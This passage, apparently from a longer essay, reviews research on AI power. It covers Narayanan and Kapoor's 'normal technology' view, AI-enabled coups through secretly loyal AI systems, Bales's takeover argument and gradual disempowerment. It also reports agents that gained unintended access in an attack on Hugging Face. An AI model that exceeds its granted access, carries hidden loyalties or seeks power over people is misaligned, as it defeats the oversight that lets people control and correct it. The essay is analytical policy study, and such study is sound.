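Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think discussions of AI risk move too quickly from what a system can do to what it can bring about in the world. By calling AI "normal", they mean that its effects depend on how people adopt it, and that adoption takes time. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

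In slides on the paper, Narayanan separates four stages. Researchers first develop a method, such as the large language model. Companies then turn it into products, such as an editor that helps people write code. Early users try the products, and eventually people and organisations change how they work. A high score on a test shows only that the first stage has gone well. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the later stages to be slowest where mistakes would do the most damage, because hospitals and power companies have good reasons to be careful.

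Narayanan and Kapoor treat power as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that a more capable system doesn't automatically have more of it, because people have to connect the system to something and let it act. They therefore think safety work should concentrate on that step, by restricting what systems have permission to do, monitoring them and making sure people can stop them. Patel also thought intelligence brings little power without authority, but Narayanan and Kapoor add this policy. If institutions keep control over access, they don't have to rely entirely on AI systems having good goals.

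The attack on Hugging Face is a problem for this policy, because the agents gained access that nobody meant to give them. But it doesn't refute the distinction between capability and power, because OpenAI could still contain the agents when it found out what they had done, and better isolation might have stopped them without making them less capable.

*AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor jump from the claim that AI's effects arrive gradually to the claim that AI is like earlier technologies. The effects could be gradual at first and then speed up. This is a fair point about speed, but the argument about power doesn't depend on how long adoption takes.

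A more serious difficulty is that institutions may choose to give capable AI systems power, as the firms in *Gradual Disempowerment* do. Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to have commercial reasons to keep AI systems under control, because badly controlled ones make expensive mistakes. That argument is persuasive when the mistakes appear quickly, as they did when a vending machine gave away a PlayStation, but less so when a system gets good results for years while its owners lose the ability to replace it. Both papers attribute AI systems' power mainly to people adopting them, but they differ on whether people will remain able to reverse this.

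### Doing without people

La Boétie's tyrant needed thousands of people to spy and fight for him. In a 2025 paper, *AI-Enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could end this dependence. Soldiers and officials can refuse orders, but if AI systems did their jobs and always obeyed, a small group could seize or keep power without persuading anybody. Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought Institute, also discussed the argument in an interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

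The paper describes three ways this could become possible. A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Someone at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into systems that the army and the civil service later buy. Those systems would appear to serve the state until that person needed them. Or a few people could have sole use of systems much better than anyone else's at designing weapons, hacking or planning a coup. This third way is more likely if AI systems take over AI research, because one company might then quickly move far ahead of its rivals.

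Coup plotters might not have to replace every soldier with a machine, because automating part of an army could change how the rest behaves. In the earlier example of a coup, an officer who prefers the government joins the plotters once he thinks their chance of success is above 60%. If obedient machines alone raised the chance above that level, even officers who opposed the coup would have reason to join it.

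This route has the least direct evidence, because no country has an army that can do without soldiers. Indirectly, it is supported by past cases in which refusal mattered, and by evidence that people find it easier to give a machine a dishonest task than to ask a person. One objection is that the people who power and repair the machines could refuse in the soldiers' place. Another is that developers could train AI systems to refuse illegal orders. A machine that reliably refused to take part in a coup might restrain a ruler better than a frightened conscript would. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules requiring such refusals, along with checks for secret loyalties and wider sharing of the most powerful systems.

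In this scenario the power belongs at first to the person giving the orders. But one commenter in an online discussion of the paper *AI-enabled coups* thinks such a coup would also make it very easy for an AI system with its own aims to take over. The plotter would have to trust AI systems to seize power for him, and he couldn't easily use people to control them. Hume's sultan had a similar problem with his mamluks, although he could guess what they wanted.

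### When an AI system's gain is people's loss

AI systems could become powerful without humans becoming powerless, though people often assume otherwise. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, shows that the simplest argument for this assumption confuses "power to" with "power over". The argument is that AI systems will gain power, that whenever one party gains power another loses it, and that people will therefore lose it. The first premise is about power to do things, which comes from resources like money and technology that are useful for almost any goal. The second premise is true only of power over others. If a researcher cures cancer, she may become rich and able to do much more, but her patients can also do more.

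Bales distinguishes three things that people could lose:

- Domination is illegitimate power over them. A good basketball coach has power over her team, but the players accept it and benefit from it, so she doesn't dominate them.
- Incapacitation is the loss of people's ability to build good lives, for instance because they can't get food or shelter.
- Disenfranchisement is the loss of human influence over how civilisation develops. People might live comfortably on Earth while AI systems decided what happened in the rest of the galaxy.

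An AI system might seek power over people to use their labour or to stop them from switching it off. Bales points out that these reasons apply only within a certain range of ability, which he calls the "Goldilocks zone". A weak system couldn't get such power, and a very strong one might have no reason to seek it, because it could do all the work better itself and people would pose no threat to it. Even inside the zone, trade could be a safer way to get people's labour than force, since people who are attacked tend to fight back, perhaps with the help of other AI systems.

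A system strong enough to ignore people could still harm them by taking land or energy they need. Whether it would do so depends mostly on its goals. In Bales's example, a system that advises on one share trade within the next minute has little use for the world's resources, but a system that tries to make as much money as possible forever would always have a use for more.

He ends with ten claims that matter to the case for radical disempowerment. Four are about goals: some AI systems will pursue goals, some of those goals will be very broad, people won't control them well enough, and the goals will give the systems a reason to seek power. Three are about strength: such systems will be more capable than people at many relevant tasks, will outnumber them, and will receive a lot of power from them voluntarily. The last three are that the Goldilocks zone exists, that force works better than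 cooperation, and that AI systems will seek power in ways that cause people to lose theirs.

If the ten claims were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all ten were true would be about 11%. Bales says disempowerment could happen without all ten being true and might not happen even if they were, so 11% is not the probability of disempowerment. He thinks the existing arguments for these claims are speculative and the question remains open.

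His paper is about AI systems that actively seize power, and he sets aside cases where many systems with modest goals do harm together. *Gradual Disempowerment* is largely about those cases. Its argument depends on people continuing to hand over decisions even when doing so becomes dangerous. It doesn't depend on AI systems having broad goals or preferring force, so doubts about those claims don't affect most of it.

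### Two conclusions from the illusion

AI systems could acquire social power even if it is, in some senses, an illusion. Only the claim that social power has no effect would rule this out, and the studies of managers count against that claim. Even if it were true, it wouldn't have protected Hugging Face, because the agents gave nobody there an order. If power depends on belief, an AI system could still acquire it, because people can believe in the system's authority as they believe in a king's. If people overestimate power, that implies only that the system would get less of it than it or its owners expected.

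Critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* rely on boards and governments to notice AI systems gaining influence and stop it. If boards and governments have much less control than people suppose, that may be a reason for worry rather than reassurance, because nobody should count on them to step in.

If power rests on belief, it could move to AI systems that aren't technically superior to people. Jedlička uses the example of a bank run, in which a sound bank can fail because customers who believe it will fail hurry to withdraw their money before others do. An AI system of ordinary ability might gain authority in a similar way. If every department head expects the others to follow the budget it draws up, one who ignores it will have to defend her choice alone, so she follows it too, whether or not she thinks it is any good.

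Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower case. When people expect AI systems to take over a kind of work, they stop training for it and firms stop paying to train them. After some years there are fewer skilled people, and firms need the AI systems more than they otherwise would have, so the expectation is partly self-fulfilling. For example, translators might lose work to a system that is worse than they are if young people had stopped learning the trade because they expected the system to be better.

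This conclusion seems correct, but it shows only that such a shift is possible. Beliefs can also shift against AI systems, and people might refuse to follow a capable one because they expect everyone else to refuse. Authority that rests on a mistaken belief is also fragile, as Seymour Cash's was when it accepted the forged minutes. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by people expecting very advanced AI, before it arrives or even if it never does. In his account, the break could as easily be conflict over AI as submission to it.

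### Why delegated power is hard to detect

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably been responsible. An intrusion breaks a rule, so investigators know what to look for and can examine the computers. Other methods can also leave evidence. The supposed sender of a forged message can deny having sent it, payments appear in bank records, and even a secret plan to replace an army with machines would require buying many of them.

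An institution can hand decisions to an AI system without breaking any rule. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as a risk without a single responsible agent or a single defining event. A person approves each step for a sensible business reason. If a board approves every proposal from its AI system, its minutes look much the same whether or not its members examined the proposals.

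Economic figures could also be misleading. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a simplified model, based on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise while AI systems take over the first tasks and collapse only shortly before the systems take over the last ones. Most people would be getting richer while they became less important to the economy, so few would have an obvious reason to complain.

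The comparison that Dahl's formula needs could also disappear if people learn from the system, as the judges in Dane County may have done. Suppose that in their first year with an AI adviser, managers pick the supplier it recommends in 95% of cases when they see its advice and 60% when they don't, so M is 0.35. Over the next five years, they learn to judge suppliers as the system does, and new staff learn from them. They now pick its choice in 90% of cases even without seeing the advice, so M has fallen to 0.05. Comparing decisions with and without advice would suggest that the system had lost most of its influence, although its preferences now shape nearly every choice. To measure the real effect, researchers would need similar managers who had never worked with the system or with people it had influenced, and after a few years there may not be any.

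Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the AI share of GDP, the amount that AI systems spend without supervision, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. Spending is fairly easy to count, but the fraction of decisions is much harder to measure because someone has to judge whether a director who signed an AI system's proposal really decided anything. An institution could make this easier by recording how its staff make decisions without AI before it delegates much to an AI system. It could then keep a randomly chosen group working without the system, and occasionally switch it off for a week to see whether anyone can still do the job.
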